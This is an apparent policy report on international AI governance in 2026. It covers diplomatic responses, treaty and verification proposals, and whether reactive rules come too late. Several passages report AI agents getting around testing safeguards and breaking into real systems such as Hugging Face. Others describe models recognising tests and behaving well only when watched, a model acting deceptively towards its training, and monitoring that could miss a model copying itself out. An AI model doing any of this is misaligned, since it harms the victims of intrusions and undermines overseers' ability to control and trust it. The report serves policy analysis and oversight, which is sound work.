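| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 6–7 July | To discuss AI in a forum open to all UN members | AI's risks and benefits in general; the forum met before the Hugging Face break-in |
| Finnish–Norwegian call, 21 September | To support common standards and explore a new institution | Recent break-ins, stated openly |
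| UN Security Council meeting, 23 September | Nothing | According to France, which called it, easier access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise |
| US–China statements, 25–26 September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Shared risks and benefits; no particular incident |
| Trump–Xi talks in Shenzhen, 19 November | By American accounts, human involvement in major military action and some "joint guardrails" | Shared risks; no particular incident |
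| *Qiushi* essay, November | Nothing; a party journal published it | Signs that frontier models are escaping human constraints |
| British call, 30 November | Nothing yet; Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 | Mainly AI that improves itself |

#### The United Nations

*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) found that 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September mentioned AI, while five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. That week the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Trump had told the General Assembly much the same.

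The Finnish–Norwegian call is the clearest link between the incidents and a diplomatic text. The statement published by the President of Finland mentions AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It calls for compulsory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and an institution able to "enable verification". The first 22 signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, but no American or Chinese leader. The governments most willing to cite the break-ins had little to lose from limits, since the companies responsible were all American.

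#### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in May but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) recounts in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The September summit got further, even though Trump posted on the morning of his meeting with Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just proposed to China's vice premier that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

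The result was a sentence or two in each government's account of the summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints them side by side, and they match closely except in their name for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Neither passage mentions Hugging Face or any other incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what one side would have to tell the other.

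In remarks released on 11 November, Bessent added that the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving either country's models, and that the two governments planned to exchange good practice for testing models before release. He gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

The summer's incidents probably contributed to the channel. The move from signing nothing in May to proposing incident notices in September was a real change, and it came after a run of incidents. But there were also louder calls for restraint from AI companies in those months, and both governments had a separate reason to want a hotline, since an attack by an uncontrolled agent could be mistaken for an attack by a government. Bessent said that one purpose was to reduce misunderstandings. The channel is more limited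 than the early-warning convention that followed Chernobyl, which, unlike the channel, defined what would trigger a notice.

#### Shenzhen

In November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China repeated in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Neither government published a text, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails", a small sign that the understanding was loose.

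The next day, Bessent described the most specific part to CNBC, saying the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. The reported agreement is broader than the understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a human who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds also counts as "involved", and no outsider could tell how carefully that person checked the list.

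#### The *Qiushi* essay

In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

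The *Qiushi* essay commits nobody to anything, and the party could use its warning to justify tighter control of Chinese companies. It is still decent evidence on the first belief. Herweg and colleagues expect people who promote a problem in an authoritarian state to address the leadership, and in China they would do that in *Qiushi*. The essay therefore weakens the claim, common among American sceptics, that Chinese leaders don't take loss of control seriously.

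#### The British call

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked for urgent international agreement on four guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them: people can direct AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt them as a Manchester Compact.

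Burnham's call followed a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department, but the timing doesn't suggest that the attack caused it. He had already told the General Assembly in September that Britain would use the G20 to seek global AI standards, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. His main reason on 30 November was that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He mentioned the attack, which he said AI tools had probably enabled, to explain new cyber defences at home. The attack may have won him a larger audience.

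Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham's government will also seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. That spares British companies from rules that their competitors don't face, but if the G20 talks stall, Britain may end up with neither an agreement nor a law.

### Treaty proposals and the proof they need

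Governments have signed one binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention of 2024, which protects human rights and democracy but doesn't limit how powerful a model may be. Proposals for frontier models range from narrow bans to a worldwide halt. A government has to be convinced of more before it signs a stricter treaty.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries proceed gradually. They would begin with small, uncontroversial agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. The first step needs almost no new evidence, because most states have already renounced biological weapons. It would also restrain states very little, so its value lies in giving officials a real agreement to practise on.

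A larger campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, began at the General Assembly in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Less than a month before that deadline, Burnham's list was the closest thing to a G20 draft.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out a conditional AI safety treaty meant to get around disagreement about the danger. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would need close oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the company's security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

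A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated gives up little by signing such a treaty, because it expects the institutes never to find a reason to order a pause. It only needs to trust that the auditors would be competent and honest. But when the institutes do find a reason, the country that hosts the model will have a strong incentive to dispute the finding, and a term as vague as "unacceptable" will make that easy. The treaty would work best if states wrote down the triggers for a pause beforehand.

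The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, would require much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor runs above 10²². By common estimates, GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times the upper limit. Members would also have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility, and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify.

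A state would sign the draft agreement only if it already believed that superintelligence could kill its own population and that no country could build it safely soon. No incident so far proves that. A break-in shows that agents can escape a test, which makes the argument easier to take seriously, but it doesn't show that a much stronger system would be fatal. The draft concedes that the political will doesn't yet exist. Its advantage is that it settles the dispute over thresholds in advance by setting a low number that inspectors can check.

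| Proposal | What a government must believe first | What it must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI-made biological weapons | Terrorists or rivals could misuse AI | Safeguards in released models |
| Conditional safety treaty | Auditors are competent and fair | Large training runs and test results |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Superintelligence would threaten every country, including its builder | Nearly all advanced chips, and some research |

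### Verification, advantage and distrust

Large-scale AI training has some features that help inspectors. It needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that are visible in satellite images and whose electricity use power companies can measure. A treaty organisation could count chips as they leave the factory, visit the data centres, and interview staff.

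Sceptics reply that finding a data centre is easier than checking what it is used for. From outside, one that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. Inspectors who go inside may learn trade and military secrets, which is why governments resist inspection. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a limit that is safe this year may be too high in three years. Limits on computation would also miss much of what went wrong in 2026, because an agent can break into a company during a test that uses a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train it.

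These are good objections to the claim that anyone could verify a treaty tomorrow. They're weaker as objections to trying, since inspectors only need to catch a large violation before the violator gains a decisive lead. Engineers can measure how large a violation inspectors would miss. Two rivals could each hide a forbidden training run among the ordinary work in one of their data centres, let the other's specialists in, and see whether they found it.

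The sceptics have a stronger historical argument about distrust. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, and secretly built an enormous germ weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders couldn't prove otherwise until the 1990s. If one side could break a treaty for nearly two decades and conceal a fatal accident, an unverified promise about AI, such as the Shenzhen understanding, deserves little confidence.

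National advantage is a harder obstacle still, because better evidence may not overcome it. Bessent said in the same CNBC interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, his government tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A country that believes it is ahead expects to give up more in a freeze than its rival, which suspects that the freeze is meant to keep it behind. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July with 29 countries, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

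Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Washington could therefore, in principle, offer Beijing chips in monitored data centres in return for inspections. American critics would reasonably object that this would help a rival catch up. Whether the trade is worth it depends on how well the monitoring works.

This is also where the two governments could learn most easily. Bessent's planned exchange on testing would be far more useful if American and Chinese specialists ran the same test on a model from each country and compared results, instead of trading documents. Each side would see whether its own model tried to escape. It would also learn whether the other side reported honestly on a minor matter before having to trust its reports on more important ones.

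## Whether reactive responses come too late

American and Chinese specialists could build trust by testing each other's models, but that might take years, and some writers on AI risk doubt that governments have them. A law, order or treaty that follows an incident can only prevent later ones. If one of the later ones is bad enough, these writers argue, a government that waits for a shock before acting will act too late. Their argument has four premises:

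1. Responses take time.
2. AI systems become more capable while governments are responding.
3. Some failures are irreversible.
4. An irreversible failure need not come after a warning clear enough to make people act.

The argument requires only that nobody can count on a clear warning, so it works even if one is fairly likely.

### Who makes the argument

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, made an older version of this argument about technology in general in 1980. While a technology is new, society can change its course easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and people's daily habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. In Collingridge's version, society can still control the technology at that stage if it has to, while the AI version adds the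 possibility that control becomes impossible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay on fire alarms that no event would serve as one for advanced AI, because experts would still disagree about how close it was until shortly before it arrived.

In 2022 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put rough numbers on a similar view. He defined a warning shot as an event about as sudden as the 11 September 2001 attacks, at least a tenth as deadly, and widely blamed on AI. He gave a 12 per cent chance that one would ever happen, and a 6 per cent chance that one would happen more than six years before AI either destroyed or saved the world. He also doubted that it would help. For an imagined warning shot in 2023, he gave an 85 per cent chance of no major effect, a 12 per cent chance of making the situation a lot worse, and a 3 per cent chance of making it a lot better. Frightened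 governments might slow down careful developers more than reckless ones, or decide that they needed powerful AI for themselves. He called the numbers unstable and said he wouldn't want to base a plan on them.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, is less fatalistic. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* she argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean, so campaigners have to do the same persuading whether or not one comes. The researchers who proposed the eight criteria for a successful warning shot take a similar position. They think it quite plausible that no warning shot will ever lead to an appropriate response, and they want governments to act now.

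### How far AI moves during the lag

The response lag is the time people take to detect a failure, disclose it, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. If a capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) over a lag of *L* months. The table applies this formula to three responses from earlier cases.

| Time taken | Response | Growth if capability doubles every 3 months | Growth if it doubles every 12 months |
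|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Chernobyl to the adoption of two nuclear conventions | 3.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 11 months | Grok's sexualised images to the start of the EU ban | 12.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 28 months | Report of the ozone hole to the adoption of the Montreal Protocol | About 645 times | 5.0 times |

In the Grok case, detection and disclosure took only days because Grok posted its images publicly. The EU then took about six months to adopt the ban and allowed about five more before it applied. A capability that doubles every three months would grow fourfold by the time the ban was adopted and about 12.7-fold by the time it applied.

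The lag would have been much longer if the failure had been hidden. Anthropic's January intrusion took seven to eight months to become public. If the EU had taken eight months to learn about Grok, the total lag would have been 19 months and the growth about 81-fold. Saving a month at any stage shortens the lag equally, so prompt transcript review by a developer can help as much as a quick vote in parliament.

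Developers can respond much faster than parliaments. OpenAI paused training within a day of disclosing its agents' behaviour on government websites. In one day, even a capability that doubles every three months grows by less than 1 per cent. So the premise that responses take time is strong for laws and treaties, but fairly weak for a developer that already knows about a problem and wants to fix it.

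#### Where the three-month figure comes from

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments in AI research. Each model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs the experiments on a single H100 chip. The score compares the model's computing time with that of the best human expert. A model that needs 10 hours of computing to reach a result that took the expert 20 scores 2.

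The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 across the tasks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' scores doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and have doubled every three months since then.

That doubling time is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Because growth is exponential, the interval implies a much wider range for total growth over the EU's eleven months, from 4.6-fold to 89-fold.

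Over 28 months, the extrapolation gives an absurd result. Multiplying Opus 5.5's score by 645 gives almost 1,500, which would mean that a model needs about a minute and a half of computing to match what an expert achieves in 40 hours, even though scoring one attempt can take several minutes. The fast trend has also lasted less than a year, and it will have to slow down at some point, though nobody knows when.

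#### Why this does not measure danger

The same experiments show much slower growth if one measures how good the models' final results were, regardless of how much computing they used. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this measure doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. At that rate, it would grow 1.7-fold during an eleven-month delay. Both trends can be real, because a model can learn to reach a good result sooner without its final result improving much.

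Models still do worse than people on another test of research judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the estimated agreement between humans was 77 per cent.

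TasteVal's tasks are also tidier than real research because models get a clear score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multipliers fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also labelled 540 of the models' official submissions and found none that introduced a component missing from the existing literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this result is better evidence about the tasks than about any gap between models and people.

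Even a perfect measure of research skill would leave out most of what makes a model dangerous, including what the model tries to do, what its developer has connected it to, who else can use it, and how well potential victims defend themselves. Anthropic's intrusions required a badly configured test as well as a capable model. Danger could stay flat through several doublings and then jump when a model gains one new ability, such as running a whole research programme without people. Safeguards can also improve during the lag.

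Research skill is still relevant, because models that choose better experiments can help build their successors sooner. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster rate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. If a shock in December 2026 started a negotiation as long as the one that followed the discovery of the ozone hole, governments would adopt the treaty in April 2029. That is more than a year before the mid-2030 date but a few months after the late-2028 one, so a plausible change in the rate is enough to make the treaty too late.

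A long delay doesn't necessarily make a rule obsolete. The EU's ban covers undressing apps built on next year's models as well as last year's, because it describes the harm without specifying the technology. A limit on the computing power used in training becomes outdated much faster. The delay in the EU ban mattered mainly because people were harmed during those eleven months.

### Failures that nobody can undo

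The argument that reactive responses come too late depends on the claim that an AI system could kill most people or gain enough power that nobody could switch it off. Some lesser AI failures are also irreversible. A developer can't recall weights it has published, and a company can't retrieve every copy of stolen data. These losses can be serious, but a country can survive them and learn from them.

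Only the catastrophe itself could prove that claim, so the evidence is bound to be indirect. The intrusions of 2026 show that agents sometimes defeat the limits set for them, but not that a stronger agent could stop a government from shutting it down.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separately assesses reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of models. It describes monitoring that reviews a model's actions afterwards, as well as controls that block an action before it happens. Reviewing afterwards works reasonably well if a model has hidden a flaw in some software, because engineers can find the flaw and remove it. It does little good if the model has already copied itself to a computer outside the company. Similarly, governments can respond adequately to a break-in with an investigation and a new law, but they have to prevent irreversible failures.

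The last chance to prevent an irreversible failure may also come well before the harm is visible. If an AI system spends months gaining access to computers and money, people could lose the ability to stop it while everything still looks normal. A response lag measured from the first visible harm would then start too late to be useful.

The Institute for Security and Technology expects that loss of control would emerge gradually, which could leave time to respond, but only if someone is watching for the right signs.

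### Whether a clear warning will come first

The developer is in the best position to see an early sign, but there is reason to doubt that developers would recognise one. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

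If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capability, it will tend to rise as they improve, and methods that miss the rise will keep producing reassuring reports. This is the best evidence for the premise about warnings, but it comes from one fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't examine the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and it is somewhat reassuring that such a critical review appeared.

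Anthropic lists similar limitations itself. A model's dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as it gets larger, and models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would let them behave well only while being tested. Anthropic's methods have still detected some change. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" in the previous report to "low". The post also notes that Anthropic had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The EU's full response to Grok also took eleven months.

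A developer can also see a worrying sign and be unable or unwilling to share it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is a respectable safety reason as well as a commercial one. But evidence that a few people have read under a confidentiality agreement can't create common knowledge the way a fire alarm does.

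People also cannot assume that the failures they see are small versions of the ones to come. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, by Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, reports on 25,400 sessions in which AI agents wrote software for Apollo Research. The costliest 1 per cent of sessions accounted for 20 per cent of the estimated cost of the agents' mistakes. Two statistical curves fit the data about equally well but differ widely on rare events. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the worst one would typically cost about $10,000 on one curve and $760,000 on the other. A long record of minor failures therefore does not show how bad the worst one could be. Total harm can also grow even as a developer makes misbehaviour rarer.

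#### Warnings that people fail to recognise

Elmore imagines a disaster that could pass without anyone learning from it. An AI system that runs hospital equipment decides that intensive-care patients would be better off dead, and several thousand die. Each hospital blames something different, such as a power cut or a bad software update. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on a different story and lost interest.

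Her real example is an experiment in which an Anthropic model behaved deceptively towards its own training. She says people working on AI safety had agreed beforehand that such a result would be a reason to stop everything. When it came, they argued about whether it was exactly what they had meant, and the opportunity to act passed.

A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes an older text by the writer Gwern, who complains that "warning shot" is circular in practice because it means an event that convinces people of a risk. Gwern argues that an AI system's early attempts to deceive or threaten someone will look clumsy, even funny, because a system too weak to do harm is usually too weak to do either well. The developer then patches the fault, and people get used to such attempts.

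Even a far bigger event would barely change some sceptics' minds. A forecasting project asked 22 people who disagreed about AI what evidence by 2030 would change their views. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with excellent records, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1 per cent. They expected to raise that to 0.25 per cent if AI caused a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. The increase may be so small because they assumed the world would respond to such a disaster and make the next one less likely. But if everyone reasoned that way, that response might never happen.

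#### What the small incidents did

The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence against these arguments. None would have counted as a warning shot under Bensinger's definition, since nobody died, yet officials and experts responded. On 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) gave the senators METR's account of the break-in and of similar patterns across the industry.

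Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that several researchers and leaders in the industry now consider the risk of losing control urgent enough to justify slowing down soon. She attributes this shift both to the incidents and to the apparent acceleration of AI progress.

One campaigner who has followed the issue for more than 15 years says that concern grew steadily over that time and very fast from the start of 2026. He thinks the problem is that people aren't paying attention, and that they mostly don't need a disaster to start, because a harmless incident or a public statement can be enough. The polls support only part of this, since the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was the same after the summer as before it. People with some power did take the subject more seriously.

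The strong form of the premise, that no warning will come, is already false. The argument needs only the weaker premise that no warning will be clear enough to produce binding rules, and that has held so far. The warnings of 2026 were clear enough to produce hearings, pauses and draft bills, but by early December they had not produced a federal law or a binding treaty. Whether later warnings lead to binding rules depends partly on how the people who receive them respond. Anyone who says that no warning has been clear enough should also say what a clear one would look like, because otherwise no evidence could disprove the premise.

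### Deciding in advance

A developer or government can shorten the lag by making an if-then commitment, which means choosing a trigger and an action in advance. For example, a developer might commit to stop using a model if it has a certain capability, until certain safeguards are in place. The debate over how to respond then happens before anyone is under pressure, and the decision stage of the lag shrinks to almost nothing. If the EU had agreed its ban in advance, only the five months of implementation would have remained, and growth during the lag would have been 3.2-fold instead of 12.7-fold.

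A trigger based on a capability can do better still, because it can go off before any incident. OpenAI's August controls on Astra worked roughly like this, since the company imposed them in response to a test result.

The lag formula can be used to estimate how early a trigger must fire. Suppose a safeguard takes five months to build and the capability doubles every three. The trigger must fire when the capability is at about a third of the dangerous level, because it will grow 3.2-fold before the safeguard is ready. If the capability doubles once a year, three-quarters of the dangerous level is early enough. This assumes that somebody knows the dangerous level, which for most AI risks nobody does. The formula still shows that a threshold set early enough for slow growth can be too late if growth speeds up.

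Detecting that a model has crossed a threshold is harder than the idea suggests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. The review was published on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covered. If a trigger depends on an outside check that takes that long, the trigger in the example would have to be set at about 13 per cent of the dangerous level to be safe, instead of a third.

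The same kind of risk had already caused a disagreement in May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and Anthropic agreed to revise it. Between that report and the August one, Anthropic also changed the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Revising a threshold as knowledge improves is sensible, and probably unavoidable. But a company that does so while its models are close to the threshold will have trouble persuading outsiders that the threshold would ever have made it act.

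Companies can also abandon their commitments to act. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, accused Anthropic of giving up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't provide enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

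Amodei has a point that a company can't foresee every situation, and that a rigid promise to stop could let a less careful rival take the lead. Anthropic also slowed down in November without any trigger that required it to. But an if-then commitment is valuable because others can rely on it. A rival deciding whether to slow down, or a government deciding whether it needs a law, learns little from a policy that the company can rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient. A trigger written into a statute is much harder to remove when its conditions are met.

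### Acting before the evidence is in

The most serious objection to acting early is that the rules may target the wrong thing, because people don't know what harm a technology will do while it is new. This is the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, and the AI Kill Switch Act, with its exemption for tests, is a small example of it. Bensinger raises the same problem for rules written in a panic. People can learn from a fright that AI is dangerous, but not which research is dangerous or what would make it safer.

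Supporters of "evidence-based AI policy" argue that governments should regulate risks that research has established and hold back on speculative ones. Governor Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The position is attractive because bad rules can block useful products, protect large companies from small competitors and use up the political goodwill needed to pass better ones.

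Critics answer that demanding proof first is itself a choice that favours delay. It puts the burden on whoever wants a rule, while most of the evidence belongs to the companies the rule would cover. Tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research on smoking, and each call sounded reasonable. The imbalance is larger in AI, because a regulator can study smokers without the industry's help but can't study an unreleased model without the developer's. Newsom's case also shows how long waiting can delay a rule. California returned to the idea of compulsory shutdown powers 26 months after he rejected it, and the state still has no such law.

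The critics are persuasive about who should bear the burden of proof, but they don't say which rule a legislator should pass, so a government that accepts their argument could still ban the wrong thing. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, suggests a more practical approach. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that nobody can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead. Companies' safety claims are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. She thinks the most urgent need is to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

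Publication would let companies copy safety methods that work, since they can't easily share details with competitors in private. It would also bring in scientists who stand to lose from a catastrophe but gain little from a faster race. Outsiders could judge the evaluators too, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra concedes that full openness is impossible. METR's report on the break-in left out the prompts and code behind its analysis, and Anthropic's worry about helping competitors speed up will apply to some of the most important findings.

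Among early rules, those that produce evidence are the least likely to address the wrong danger. Legislators can require developers to monitor their models, keep records and give outside researchers access without knowing which danger is real, because the same records are useful for studying deception, hacking or carelessness. Such rules also speed up detection and disclosure in every later response. But they don't stop failures themselves, so they offer no protection if an irreversible one happens before governments respond.

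Collingridge advised people who must decide in ignorance to prefer choices that are easy to correct. This advice favours laws with expiry dates, thresholds that regulators can adjust, and model releases that a developer can withdraw. It counts against publishing the weights of a model whose abilities nobody has tested properly.

### How much early action is worth

All four premises hold in some form. Responses that need a legislature or several governments take many months, and AI improves in that time by every measure cited here, although nobody knows how much more dangerous this makes it. Irreversible failures exist, but the case for the largest kind rests on reasoning rather than recorded cases. A clear warning may come first, but METR's reviews give good reason not to rely on one.

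This evidence supports the view that waiting to respond is indefensible only for failures that are both irreversible and likely to arrive without a usable warning. A response that arrives after eleven months is late for the people already harmed, but it still protects others if society can survive and correct the failure, as it can with most AI incidents.

For those dangers, how much to do in advance also depends on the probability, *p*, that the danger is real, which the four premises leave out. Let *m* be the chance that no usable warning comes in time, *H* the harm and *C* the cost of acting early. Assuming that early action works, it is worth taking, roughly, if *p* × *m* × *H* is greater than *C*. In the forecasting project, the concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. The two groups could agree on all four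 premises and still differ by a factor of about 170 over how much early action is worth.

Such a gap makes agreement on a worldwide halt unlikely, since a halt is very expensive if the sceptics are right. Agreement on cheap measures is more likely. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is about one in a thousand can still want developers to monitor their own models, tell victims promptly and know how to switch an agent off, because the benefits of those measures would have covered their cost in the summer of 2026.
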